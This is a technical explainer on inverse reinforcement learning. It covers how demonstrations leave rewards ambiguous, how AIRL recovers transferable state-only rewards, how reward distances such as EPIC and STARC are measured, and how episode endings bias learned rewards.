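Under the habit reward, the learner merely mimics the expert, still pressing "move" in A 80 per cent of the time even though this now leaves it in A. Under the deposit reward, it presses "move" in A about 4 times in a million. That button still carries a penalty of 9.22, but the other one now leads to B without a deposit, and leaving B still gives the refund. So the learner keeps circling to collect refunds, like the bicycle, and its probability of pressing "move" in B rises from 20 to about 95 per cent.

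Most people watching the expert would have guessed that it likes being in B. A third reward matches this guess. With v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 1.54, the formula gives −1.61 for both buttons in A and −0.07 for both in B, so the reward depends only on the location. After the swap, a learner with this reward presses "move" in A only 20 per cent of the time, because the other button now leads to B. With the other two rewards, it presses "move" there 80 per cent of the time and almost never. The original demonstrations give no reason to choose between the three.

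A learner could assume that the reward depends only on the state, as AIRL does in the version meant for transfer. Cao and colleagues showed that, in a deterministic environment, the expert's behaviour then determines the reward up to a constant exactly when chains of *linked* states connect all the states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them, depending on the action. Here A can lead to A or B, so the condition holds. It fails if, for example, the environment always alternates between two groups of states, because we can then add c to every reward in one group and subtract c/γ from every reward in the other without changing behaviour.

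The assumption that the reward depends only on the state may also be false, and sometimes the policy contradicts it. In our example, the expert's choices in A and in B both imply that v(B) exceeds v(A) by 1.54. If the expert stayed in B 90 per cent of the time, the choices in B would imply a difference of 2.44 while those in A still implied 1.54, so no state-only reward would fit both.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

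This ambiguity need not matter if the learner only has to act well in the environment where it watched the expert. The habit and deposit rewards differ in almost every way, yet they rank all policies in the same order in that environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general result for two standard models of a noisy expert, one of which is maximum causal entropy. Any reward that exactly fits the expert's behaviour ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, provided the dynamics and discount factor stay the same and the expert behaves as the model assumes.

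The guarantee is weaker for a perfect expert. The learned reward then has the right optimal policies but, except in trivial environments, may rank the others wrongly. This can cause trouble in practice because reinforcement learning often stops at a good but suboptimal policy, and a reward that ranks suboptimal policies wrongly could lead it to a poor one.

Changing the dynamics removes the guarantees. The deposit reward in the button example failed only because we stored it as a number for each state and button. If it had depended on actually arriving in B, the learner could not have avoided the deposit under the new wiring, which is why the shaping theorem of 1999 holds in all environments. But a reward that depends on the next state has another ambiguity, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022)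 calls *S′-redistribution*. The expert's choices depend only on the average reward of an action over the states it may lead to. We can therefore raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another without changing that average, and we can set the reward for an impossible outcome to anything. In the original wiring, "move" never keeps the expert in A, so the reward for that outcome can be anything, and the swap makes that outcome common.

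Even a small change in transition probabilities can make rewards that fit the same demonstrations disagree about an action. Suppose our simulated runner takes a long stride, which keeps it upright 90 per cent of the time on flat ground, and the demonstrations fix the average reward of the stride at 1. A reward of 26.25 for staying upright and −226.25 for falling has this average, and so does −23.75 for staying upright and 223.75 for falling. On a slope where the runner stays upright only half the time, the stride's average reward is −100 under the first and 100 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any average value we choose, some reward that fits the demonstrations gives the action that value wherever the new dynamics differ at all from the old. They conclude that a reward learned from a single environment cannot be guaranteed to transfer when rewards may depend on the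 next state.

Rewards that depend only on state and action have no S′-redistribution, and their ambiguity is smaller. The deposit example shows that this ambiguity can still be large enough for the learned policy to go badly wrong.

The problem is partly specific to demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues also studied people's judgements about which of two pieces of behaviour is better. If the pieces can be any length and people err more often when the two are close in value, unlimited judgements determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, because the size of each difference can be calculated from the error rate. This result depends heavily on people's errors following the assumed pattern. If people only compare whole trajectories from the usual starting states, some shaping remains undetectable.

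### Watching the expert under other conditions

A learner can separate immediate from future reward by watching an expert who weighs the future differently. Suppose another expert has the same reward but γ = 0, and so cares only about the current step. This expert would press "move" in A 80 per cent of the time under the habit reward, 50 per cent under the location reward, and about once in 2,000 presses under the deposit reward. The learner could therefore tell the three rewards apart by watching how often this expert presses "move".

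Cao and colleagues proved that two experts with the same reward are enough to determine it up to a constant, if their discount factors or dynamics differ in the right way. The condition is that

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action

has no solution in which the functions w and w̃ both vary from state to state. Here γ and E belong to one expert's environment, and γ̃ and Ẽ to the other's. A solution in which both vary would be a change to the reward that neither expert's behaviour reveals. There is one equation for each state-action pair and only two unknowns for each state, so the condition usually holds if the actions have sufficiently varied effects. In the button example, watching the same expert with the original and the swapped wiring is enough.

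*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that a computer can run. The test stacks the dynamics of the two environments into one matrix and computes its rank, the number of linearly independent columns. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. A similar test works for three or more experts. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, there are fewer unknowns, so the requirement is easier to meet.

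Passing the test doesn't ensure a good estimate of the reward, because in practice the learner has to estimate the policies and dynamics from data. Cao and colleagues warn that if the equations only just determine the reward, small errors in these estimates cause large errors in the reward.

Some ambiguity remains however many experts are observed. Rolland and colleagues consider *exogenous* variables, such as the weather or a stock market, which change over time but which the agent doesn't affect. A driver may love sunshine, but this preference never shows in the driving because no choice of route changes the weather. This ambiguity is harmless unless someone uses the learned reward in a setting where the agent can affect the variable. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward fitted to two experts produces the optimal policy in a third environment, even though the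 reward itself remains ambiguous.

A deadline can replace a second expert. With one step left, an expert has no later rewards to consider, apart from any reward for the final state, so it behaves as if γ were 0. Cao and colleagues showed that a learner can recover a reward that doesn't change over time from a single expert if it knows the final reward and sees how the expert's policy changes as the deadline approaches. The expert must also be able to reach every state, and the actions must have sufficiently varied effects. In the button example, an episode of two steps is enough.

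### Choosing where to watch

Two environments may be enough in theory, but only if they are well chosen. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grids with the same reward features but different layouts. A learner taught only in the first grid can fail in the second, even with unlimited feedback, while a learner taught in the second finds a reward that works in both.

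Amin and Singh let the learner choose the environments in which it observes the expert. If the learner can set any dynamics, the number of experiments it needs to recover the reward up to units grows only logarithmically. If it must choose from a fixed list, picking the most informative environment at each turn is close to optimal. Amin and Singh assume a perfect expert and a reward that depends only on the state.

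*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to noisy experts and rewards that depend on the action. For each available environment, the method estimates how much the expert's best policy would change if the reward changed in a given direction. Shaping that has no effect on the policy in that environment scores zero, because no number of demonstrations there could reveal it. The method first observes the expert in each environment to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly chooses the environment that would reveal most about what is still uncertain. After the first phase, the loss from using the learned reward in any of these environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments there are. In a new environment, parts of the reward that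 none of the old ones revealed may cause a further loss, which more demonstrations cannot reduce.

The researchers tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave each learner 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments and measured its greatest loss over 1,000 new ones. In the "uniform" sets, a reward learned in one environment transferred poorly to all the others, while in the "mixed" sets, how well it transferred varied between pairs of environments.

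| Method | Uniform sets | Mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| First phase, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With a single environment, policies trained on the learned rewards did worse than behavioural cloning, even though the rewards were supposed to transfer better than a copied policy. The deposit reward suggests that this happens because a learner that plans with a reward will exploit whatever the demonstrations left undetermined, whereas a copied policy still does roughly what the expert did. Active choice helped much less in the uniform sets, where watching the expert in each environment in turn was nearly as good.

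Villin and colleagues also tested the method on sets of 100 small mazes with three possible goals. Choosing mazes actively from the start worked as well with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. The method often chose unsolvable mazes, in which every goal was walled off. The expert wandered at random in these, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another. In all these tests, the expert was a program that followed the assumed model exactly, with a known level of randomness, and the environments were small enough to solve without approximation. Villin and colleagues leave larger problems and neural network rewards to future work.

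Extra environments still can't reveal the reward in states the expert never visits. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026) address this in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by pooling data from several agents that pursue different rewards in the same environment. They assume all these rewards are combinations of a few shared components. An agent then needn't visit every state, as long as some of the others do.

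### Measuring the distance between two rewards

To judge a learned reward against the true one, we need a distance that ignores harmless differences. Subtracting one from the other won't do, since doubling a reward changes every entry and no behaviour. Gleave and colleagues proposed a measure called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It has two steps. The first removes shaping by replacing each reward r with

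C(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + E[γr(s′,A,S′) − r(s,A,S′) − γr(S,A,S′)],

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. Any potential added to r cancels in this expression. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores scale and constant shifts, so the distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in these ways or by shaping, and 1 for exact opposites. In the experiments of Gleave and colleagues, the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted the return of policies trained on the learned reward, even in environments not used for learning.

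EPIC does not use the environment's dynamics. If we draw states and actions uniformly, the distance between the habit and deposit rewards is 0.91, which makes them near opposites under EPIC even though they produce the same policy in the original environment. The calculation includes transitions that never happen there, such as pressing "move" in A and remaining in A. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes the related criticism that a learned reward is often inaccurate on transitions unlike those in its training data, and EPIC's first step relies on its values there.

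*STARC* (2023) introduced a family of distances that do use the dynamics. Skalse and Abate define them in three steps. The first removes both shaping and S′-redistribution. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy, compute the value V(s) of each state under it, and replace the reward of each action by the average of r(s,a,s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over its possible next states. The second step divides the result by its size, so that scale no longer matters. The third measures the distance between the two rewards after both have been transformed this way.

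A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate relate this distance to *regret*, the true return lost by switching to a policy whose return under the learned reward is at least as high. The largest possible regret, as a share of the range of true returns, lies between two constant multiples of the distance. A small distance therefore guarantees that any such switch loses little true return, and a large distance means that some switch would lose a lot.

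With the original wiring, the STARC distance between the habit and deposit rewards is 0. After the swap, it is about 0.94 in Skalse and Abate's standard version, where the maximum is 1. The rewards have not changed, so we cannot use a distance measured in the training environment to determine how well a learned reward will work in a different one.

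## How AIRL recovers a reward and how well it transfers

Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to recover a reward for reuse in a changed environment. Its training loop is almost the same as GAIL's, but its discriminator has a special form that yields a usable reward once the learner has matched the expert. They split that reward into two parts and keep only the part that should still hold when the dynamics change.

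### From whole trajectories to single steps

AIRL grew out of a proposal by Finn and colleagues in 2016 for doing maximum entropy IRL with a GAN. Their discriminator judges a whole trajectory τ at once:

D(τ) = exp(f(τ)) / (exp(f(τ)) + π(τ)).

The function f gives each trajectory a learned score. The other term, π(τ), is the probability of the trajectory under the current policy, which the program calculates. Once the learner has matched the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, which requires exp(f(τ)) = π(τ). The score is then the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes that trajectory. In the model of Ziebart and colleagues, where a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward, this logarithm is the total reward plus a constant.

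Finn and colleagues worked out the theory but didn't test it. Fu and colleagues did, and the method failed on all but the simplest of four tasks. With 50 demonstrations of a simulated swimmer, it scored −10.6, barely more than the −11.5 for random actions, while the expert scored 141.1. They attribute the failure to overfitting and the high variance of estimates based on whole trajectories. A run of 1,000 steps gives a trajectory-level discriminator one example, whereas GAIL's discriminator gets 1,000. Small errors also add up, so if f is too high by 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps, the total error is 10 and D is 0.99995 instead of 0.5. A single score for the whole run also gives little information about which of the policy's 1,000 actions to change.

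AIRL applies the same form to each state-action pair:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)).

The learner's reward is the logit, ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to

f(s,a) − ln π(a|s).

The average of −ln π(a|s) over the policy's actions is the policy's entropy in state s. A learner trained on this reward therefore solves the maximum causal entropy problem, with f as the reward and an entropy bonus of weight 1.

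Training the discriminator also corresponds to a step of IRL. In maximum causal entropy IRL, the demonstrations become more likely when f rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the pairs that the best policy for f would produce. Finding that policy after every change to f would be slow, so AIRL instead uses a mixture of expert pairs and pairs from the learner's current policy, weighted to correct for the difference. Fu and colleagues show that the discriminator's update to f matches the IRL update when the learner's policy is the best one for the current f.

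### A reward for mimicry

At the end of an ideal run D is 0.5 for every pair, just as in GAIL. But because the discriminator contains π explicitly, this now implies that exp(f(s,a)) equals the expert's probability of the action, so

f(s,a) = ln π_expert(a|s).

In the earlier example with one state, where the expert goes left 75 per cent of the time, f converges to −0.29 for left and −1.39 for right. A new learner trained on f with an entropy bonus of weight 1 would also go left 75 per cent of the time. GAIL's reward at the same point is 0.69 for both actions.

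Under the entropy model, ln π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of being in state s. This difference is the expert's *advantage*, which measures how good an action is compared with what the expert can expect in that state. It is a valid reward because the expert's policy is optimal for it, but it already includes expected future rewards, which depend on the dynamics of the training environment. In the example with two buttons, the advantage is the habit reward, which favors pressing the expert's usual button even after the button's function has changed.

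Before the learner has matched the expert, f contains something else as well. For the best possible discriminator,

f(s,a) = ln π_expert(a|s) + ln( expert's visits to s / learner's visits to s ),

so the reward still depends on where the current learner goes. Fu and colleagues ran into a related problem in practice. Rewards taken from the end of training were hard to use for training a new policy from scratch, because they had overfitted to the latest version of the old one. To reduce this, they trained the discriminator on learner pairs from the previous 20 rounds.

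### Splitting off the shaping

The repair is to build f out of two functions of the state:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The terms in h have the form of reward shaping. The function h is meant to absorb the part of the advantage that comes from future rewards and leave the immediate reward in g. After training, the user discards h and the old policy, then trains a new policy on g wherever one is needed.

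To see why this can work, suppose the true reward is r(s) and every action leads to one certain next state. The expert's advantage is then r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), and at the optimum f must equal it for every possible step from s to s′. Collecting everything that depends on s on one side gives

g(s) − h(s) − r(s) + V(s) = γ( V(s′) − h(s′) ).

The left side doesn't depend on which state follows s, so V − h must have the same value in every state that can follow s. Two states are linked if they can both follow the same state. If chains of links connect all the states, V − h equals a constant c everywhere, and substituting it gives g(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)c. So g and h match the true reward and the true value function, each up to a constant. In the two-button example, this form selects the location reward, which most people would have guessed.

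The theorem needs all of these conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state, so it cannot include a penalty for effort.
- The dynamics are deterministic.
- Chains of linked states connect all the states.
- The expert follows the maximum causal entropy model, and the learner uses the right discount factor and weight on randomness.
- Training reaches its optimum, with a perfect discriminator and a learner that has matched the expert.

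The leftover constant does not change which policy is best, as long as all episodes have the same length. A handful of demonstrations cannot guarantee that f equals the advantage in every state where it has to, because they leave out many of those states.

Fu and colleagues also argue that a reward must depend only on the state if it is to give the right policy under all dynamics. This holds for rewards that depend on the state and action. If every action has the same effect, a state-only true reward makes all actions equally good, but a reward that varies with the action favors some over others. They also state the result for rewards that depend on the next state, but that claim is too strong, because a shaped version of the true reward also gives the right policy under all dynamics.

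### When linked states are enough

Linked states may not be enough to recover the reward when transitions are random. Cao and colleagues give the example of a world where any state may follow any other, so all the states are linked, but each state has only one action. The expert never makes a choice, so its behaviour gives no information about the reward. The expert must be able to influence which of the linked states comes next. They proved that linked states are enough in a random environment if every state has as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states. More generally, the policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when only constant functions of the state have the same expected next value under every action.

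Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed replacing the linked-states condition with a test on P, the matrix of probabilities of moving between the n states under the expert's policy. The test requires P − I to have rank n − 1, where I is the identity matrix. Their three-state example shows that linked states are not enough. The middle state leads to each of the three with probability one third, and each outer state leads only to itself. All three are linked, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2.

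This example is a real failure only if the thirds come from chance, because then the expert made no choice and the reward is undetermined. If the expert is instead choosing among three actions whose results are certain, those choices reveal how much it values each state, and by Cao and colleagues' theorem the reward is determined up to a constant. The matrix P is the same in both cases because it mixes the expert's choices with chance. The world with one action per state also wrongly passes the rank test, since P − I has rank n − 1 even though the behaviour reveals nothing about the reward.

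Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a proof that large random transition matrices pass the rank test with high probability. They conclude that when AIRL transfers badly, the cause is the reinforcement learning algorithm inside it. The proof may be right, but passing the rank test does not establish that the reward is determined, so the proof does not rule out AIRL itself as the cause.

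### Random worlds, a maze and a disabled ant

Fu and colleagues first tried AIRL on small random worlds with 16 states and 4 actions. The true reward was 1 for acting in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. With a state-only g, AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, it recovered a shaped advantage. They drew new transition probabilities and computed the best policy for each learned reward. The state-only reward gave optimal behaviour, while the action-dependent one did only slightly better than acting at random.

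These worlds probably had random transitions, which the theorem about g does not cover. In that case, f only estimates the advantage from a single observed outcome. The success still fits Cao and colleagues' general condition. The expert's policy provides three independent comparisons between actions in each of 16 states, or 48 in all, to determine 15 differences in value.

The next experiment used a small maze in which a point had to reach a goal. During training, a wall forced the point to go around on the left, but in the test it had to go around on the right. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The GAIL policy and the action-dependent rewards led the point along its old path, which the wall now blocked.

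In the hardest test, the expert was a four-legged "ant" that ran forward. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled two of its front legs, so the old gait no longer worked. With a new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward, the ant turned to face forward and crawled with its two hind legs. The table gives average returns over five runs.

| What the disabled ant used | Return |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
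| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on the trajectory-level method's state-only reward | −43.4 |
| New policy trained on the trajectory-level method's action-dependent reward | −44.8 |
| Old GAIL policy, unchanged | −58.8 |

A policy trained on AIRL's reward learned a new way of moving, which no copied policy could have done. But it scored only 41 per cent of what the same optimiser achieved with the true reward, so the learned reward was either wrong in some respects or harder to learn from.

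The comparison with GAIL is also uneven, because the AIRL learner could practise with the disabled body, while the GAIL policy had to use its old gait. A fairer comparison would freeze GAIL's discriminator and train a new policy on its output. The trajectory-level method differed from AIRL in more than its use of trajectories, since its discriminator was a small neural network, while AIRL's g was a weighted sum of the state variables. Some of AIRL's success may come from this simpler function, which can easily express a reward for moving forward if forward speed is one of the variables, and has less room to encode the details of one gait.

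### What the state-only restriction costs

In the original environments, with 50 demonstrations, the version of AIRL whose reward could depend on the action did about as well as GAIL, averaged over five runs.

| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, reward on state and action | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
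| AIRL, state-only reward | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Trajectory-level method | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |

Fu and colleagues took this as evidence against the belief that IRL is an indirect and less efficient way to imitate. However, the version that matched GAIL was the one that learns an advantage, which failed the transfer tests. The state-only version, which did transfer, earned less than half as much reward on the half-cheetah.

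The paper does not explain this drop. A likely reason is that the true reward included a penalty for effort, as MuJoCo rewards typically do. This penalty depends on the action, so a function of the state alone cannot express it. The learner would then have no direct reason to avoid wasteful movements, and would lose return when scored with the true reward.

But the effort penalty probably isn't the full explanation, because the ant and the swimmer usually have one too, and on those tasks the state-only version earned only 12 and 2 per cent less than the action-dependent one. The penalty may matter more for the half-cheetah, or a weighted sum of state variables may be too simple for that task. Training an expert without an effort penalty and repeating the comparison would help decide between these explanations.

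If effort is the cause, the restriction that removes shaping also removes something the expert cared about. A designer who wants a reward that transfers has to know in advance that the expert cares only about states, and the demonstrations may not be enough to show this.

### The choice of policy optimiser

Fu and colleagues used TRPO to train their policies. Later researchers often replaced it with soft actor-critic (SAC), which needs fewer interactions with the environment because it reuses data from older versions of the policy. SAC also gives the policy a bonus for randomness. Several of these researchers reported that AIRL transferred poorly.

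Zhang and colleagues argue that SAC was the cause. They compared it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from runs of the current policy. On four MuJoCo tasks in the original environments, AIRL with SAC learned faster than AIRL with PPO and came close to the expert's return. But rewards learned with PPO transferred better. Rewards learned with SAC transferred badly in all five tests, which were three changes of maze, the disabled ant, and an ant with legs twice as long. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy on it with SAC worked best, and came close to training with SAC on the true reward.

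So the learner that imitated the expert better recovered the worse reward. A high return in the training environment is a poor guide for choosing a reward to reuse.

The two papers from this group explain the result differently. The earlier one attributes it to the bonus SAC gives for randomness. It proves that the bonus adds a term to the learned reward that depends on how random the expert's next action is, and therefore on the dynamics of the old environment. But the proof assumes an expert who maximises return without this bonus, whereas AIRL's derivation assumes an expert whose objective includes one.

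In the later paper, Zhang and colleagues blame the reuse of old data. Correcting for the difference between the old and current policies means weighting each update by a ratio of their probabilities, which makes the updates noisier. But SAC in its usual form does not use such ratios, so this explanation does not quite fit either. Testing an optimiser that reuses data but has no bonus could separate the two causes. The earlier paper tested one, TD3, but vanishing gradients hampered it while it was still learning to imitate.

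The results stayed good when the researchers took the reward from different points late in training, and when they used either 10,000 or a million recorded steps from the expert. Even 10,000 steps is about 50 times as many as in the smallest half-cheetah dataset in the GAIL paper, so these experiments do not show how well AIRL's rewards transfer when demonstrations are scarce.

Szot and colleagues introduced a different method, BC-IRL, in 2023. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, maximum entropy methods try to make the reward high around the demonstrations, while BC-IRL adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations more closely. In principle, though, BC-IRL still cannot distinguish a reward from a shaped version of it.

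### Training new policies on frozen rewards

Two studies from 2026 froze learned rewards and trained new policies on them from scratch, without changing the dynamics. This is easier than the disabled-ant test, but a learned reward can still fail it. During adversarial training the reward keeps changing in response to the learner, but once it is frozen, a new learner can exploit any mistake in it for as long as training lasts.

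In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) studied 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 7 kilometres wide. At each step a ship could stay in its cell or move to a neighbouring one. The features covered ice, wind, waves, the ship itself and the position of its destination. The researchers learned several rewards from the voyages, froze each one, and trained a new agent on it with PPO. The table shows how often the new agents reached their destinations on journeys from ships not in the training data.

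| Frozen reward | Destination reached |
|---|---|
| AIRL's state-only g | 80.9% (± 6.1) |
| GAIL's −ln(1 − D) | 61.7% (± 10.6) |
| Logit of an ordinary discriminator | 59.1% (± 1.1) |
| Weighted sum of features, maximum causal entropy IRL | 38.5% at best, later 17.5% |
| None (random moves) | 8.9% |

The state-only g did best, as the theory suggests for deterministic dynamics like these. GAIL's reward also trained a new agent fairly well, even though its discriminator should contain no reward information if training reaches its optimum. The discriminator evidently still distinguished useful moves from useless ones when training stopped. The ant experiment lacked this fairer comparison. AIRL's lead is much smaller here, though the result comes from only three runs per method and unchanged dynamics.

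The new agent did worse the longer it trained on the weighted sum of features. It learned to loiter in high-reward areas and stopped travelling to its destination. Yet when Vaidheeswaran and colleagues used this reward to plan routes directly, the routes resembled the real ones more closely than routes from the ordinary discriminator's logit, which were 12 to 14 times too long. Behavioural cloning predicted the ships' next moves better than AIRL or GAIL did, but it provides no reward for training a new agent. The best method therefore depends on whether the goal is to predict the next move, reproduce a route or train a new agent.

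Nobody knows the true reward in this study. A captain presumably wants to reach port and also cares about fuel, time and the risk from ice. An agent could reach every destination while ignoring all three, so the percentages in the table measure only one part of what the captains wanted.

In simulated tasks, researchers can compare the learned reward with the true one. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares them on the same state-action pairs for nine methods. The tasks were three mazes, a kitchen, a robot hand turning a pen, and pushing a block into place. For AIRL, the average correlation between the two rewards was 0.66, ranging from 0.44 in the kitchen to 0.77 in the largest maze. Shaping can lower the correlation, so some of the disagreement may be harmless. But a learned reward could also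 correlate well on these pairs and still be badly wrong on pairs that only a new policy would visit.

Chen and colleagues' own method averaged 0.77 and, in most tasks, trained in less than half the time of the fastest alternative. It does not train a policy against a discriminator. They train a model of the expert's actions, then work out Q(s,a) from how an action's probability changes when the action changes slightly. This leaves one unknown number for each state, the same ambiguity that Cao and colleagues identified. Chen and colleagues fill it in by preferring small rewards that fit together from one step to the next, and by setting the value to zero once an episode is over. New policies trained on the resulting rewards did worse without this step. But the preference for small rewards is an assumption about the expert, as is AIRL's restriction to states.

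Another option, proposed by Villin and colleagues, is to replace the assumption with evidence by watching the expert in several environments. In robotics, spreading the demonstrations over several environments may take little extra effort because, as they point out, a laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction, whereas every demonstration takes a skilled operator's time.

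## How the end of an episode distorts the learned reward

AIRL recovers the true reward only up to a constant, which is harmless if all episodes have the same length. In many tasks, though, the length varies. A hopper's episode ends when it falls, and a robot arm's may end when it touches the right block. Adding a small constant to the reward at every step then favors longer episodes, while subtracting one favors shorter episodes. Each formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward adds or subtracts such a constant, usually unintentionally.

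### Nothing after the end

The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of reinforcement learning environments, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. *Termination* means the robot reached a state that ends the task, such as success or a fall. *Truncation* means an outside condition, usually a time limit, cut the run short. Standard code counts all reward after termination as zero.

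Giving zero reward after an episode ends is reasonable when the reward is hand-written, because the designer chooses the other rewards with that zero in mind. The hopper's designer, for example, included a bonus for every step it stays upright, so it loses all the later bonuses if it falls. Nobody adjusts a learned reward in this way. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that GAIL and AIRL still use the zero, and that it can determine what the learner does.

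Suppose the discriminator's output D is 0.5 for every state-action pair. GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), is then 0.693 per step. With γ = 0.99, a learner that never stops receives a discounted total of 69.3, which it would give up by ending the episode now. If the reward is ln D instead, the reward is −0.693 per step, and ending the episode now avoids a total of −69.3. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the incentive to prolong the episode *survival bias* and the incentive to end it *termination bias*.

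AIRL's reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), is zero when D is 0.5, so it favours neither longer nor shorter episodes once the learner matches the expert. Early in training, however, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's behaviour from the expert's. If D is 0.01 on the learner's state-action pairs, the reward is about −4.6 per step, and in a task where falling ends the episode, the learner can limit its losses by falling as soon as possible.

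In reward-shaping theory, adding a constant c to the reward at every step is the same as shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state, here −69.3. In an episode that ends, shaping changes the return by one term for the first state and one for the final state, so it is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of policies only if the final state's potential is zero. A potential of −69.3 everywhere violates this condition, which *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) includes in its definition of shaping for tasks that end.

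### Three states and a pointless loop

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate survival bias with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The start leads only to the middle. From the middle, the learner can go to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to the start. The expert goes straight to the goal. The learner goes back once before finishing, so it takes four steps instead of two. For each move, the discriminator compares its share of the expert's steps with its share of the learner's steps.

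| Move | Share of expert's steps | Share of learner's steps | D | −ln(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Middle to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.67 | 1.099 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.99, the direct path earns 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78. The path with the loop earns 0.693 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.693 + 0.97 × 1.099 = 2.44. (Kostrikov and colleagues give the rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, the same values in base-10 logarithms.) The discriminator assigns zero probability to the step back coming from the expert, but the lowest reward it can give is zero. Stepping back therefore only delays the last move's reward slightly, and it lets the learner collect the first move's reward again. The direct path would earn more only if the first move's reward were less than about 2 per cent of the last move's.

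Starting from a perfect copy of the expert would not help. D would then be 0.5 on both of the expert's moves, so the direct path would earn 1.38 and the loop at least 2.05. The result that GAIL's learner ends up matching the expert does not apply here, because it concerns policies whose discounted visits all add up to the same total, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. If episodes can stop, the totals differ. The direct path has 1.99 discounted visits and the loop has 3.94, so the learner can raise its return by making more visits.

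Jena and colleagues extend the argument to longer paths. They imagine a discriminator that gives a fixed reward for the expert's action in each state and nothing for any other. A learner can follow the expert until the last step, then alternate forever between a wrong action and a right one. This earns more than finishing the episode whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.618. A smaller γ is hardly a remedy, because at 0.618 a reward ten steps away already counts for less than 1 per cent of its value.

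### Hopping without an expert

If survival bias is strong enough, it should produce some of the right behaviour without any demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, where an episode ends early if the robot falls. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state-action pair and trained a policy on the resulting constant reward. The policy scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. Hopper's true reward includes a bonus of 1 for each upright step, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot could get about this score by standing still. The policy also outscored behavioural cloning, which learned from expert demonstrations but was at a disadvantage because they were subsampled.

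In the robot-arm tests, by contrast, a good policy finishes quickly. In one simulated task, the arm had to reach a chosen block out of three in as few steps as possible. In the other, it had to push one block until it was next to another. People recorded the demonstrations with a virtual reality headset and a hand controller. With the reward −ln(1 − D) and no special treatment of the end, the learner failed completely, even with 600 full demonstrations. With a learned reward for the end state, it soon succeeded, although the human demonstrations were noisy and probably not optimal. The successful learner may also have used a different reward formula, because the algorithm printed by Kostrikov and colleagues uses AIRL's. The end-state reward may therefore not explain all of the improvement.

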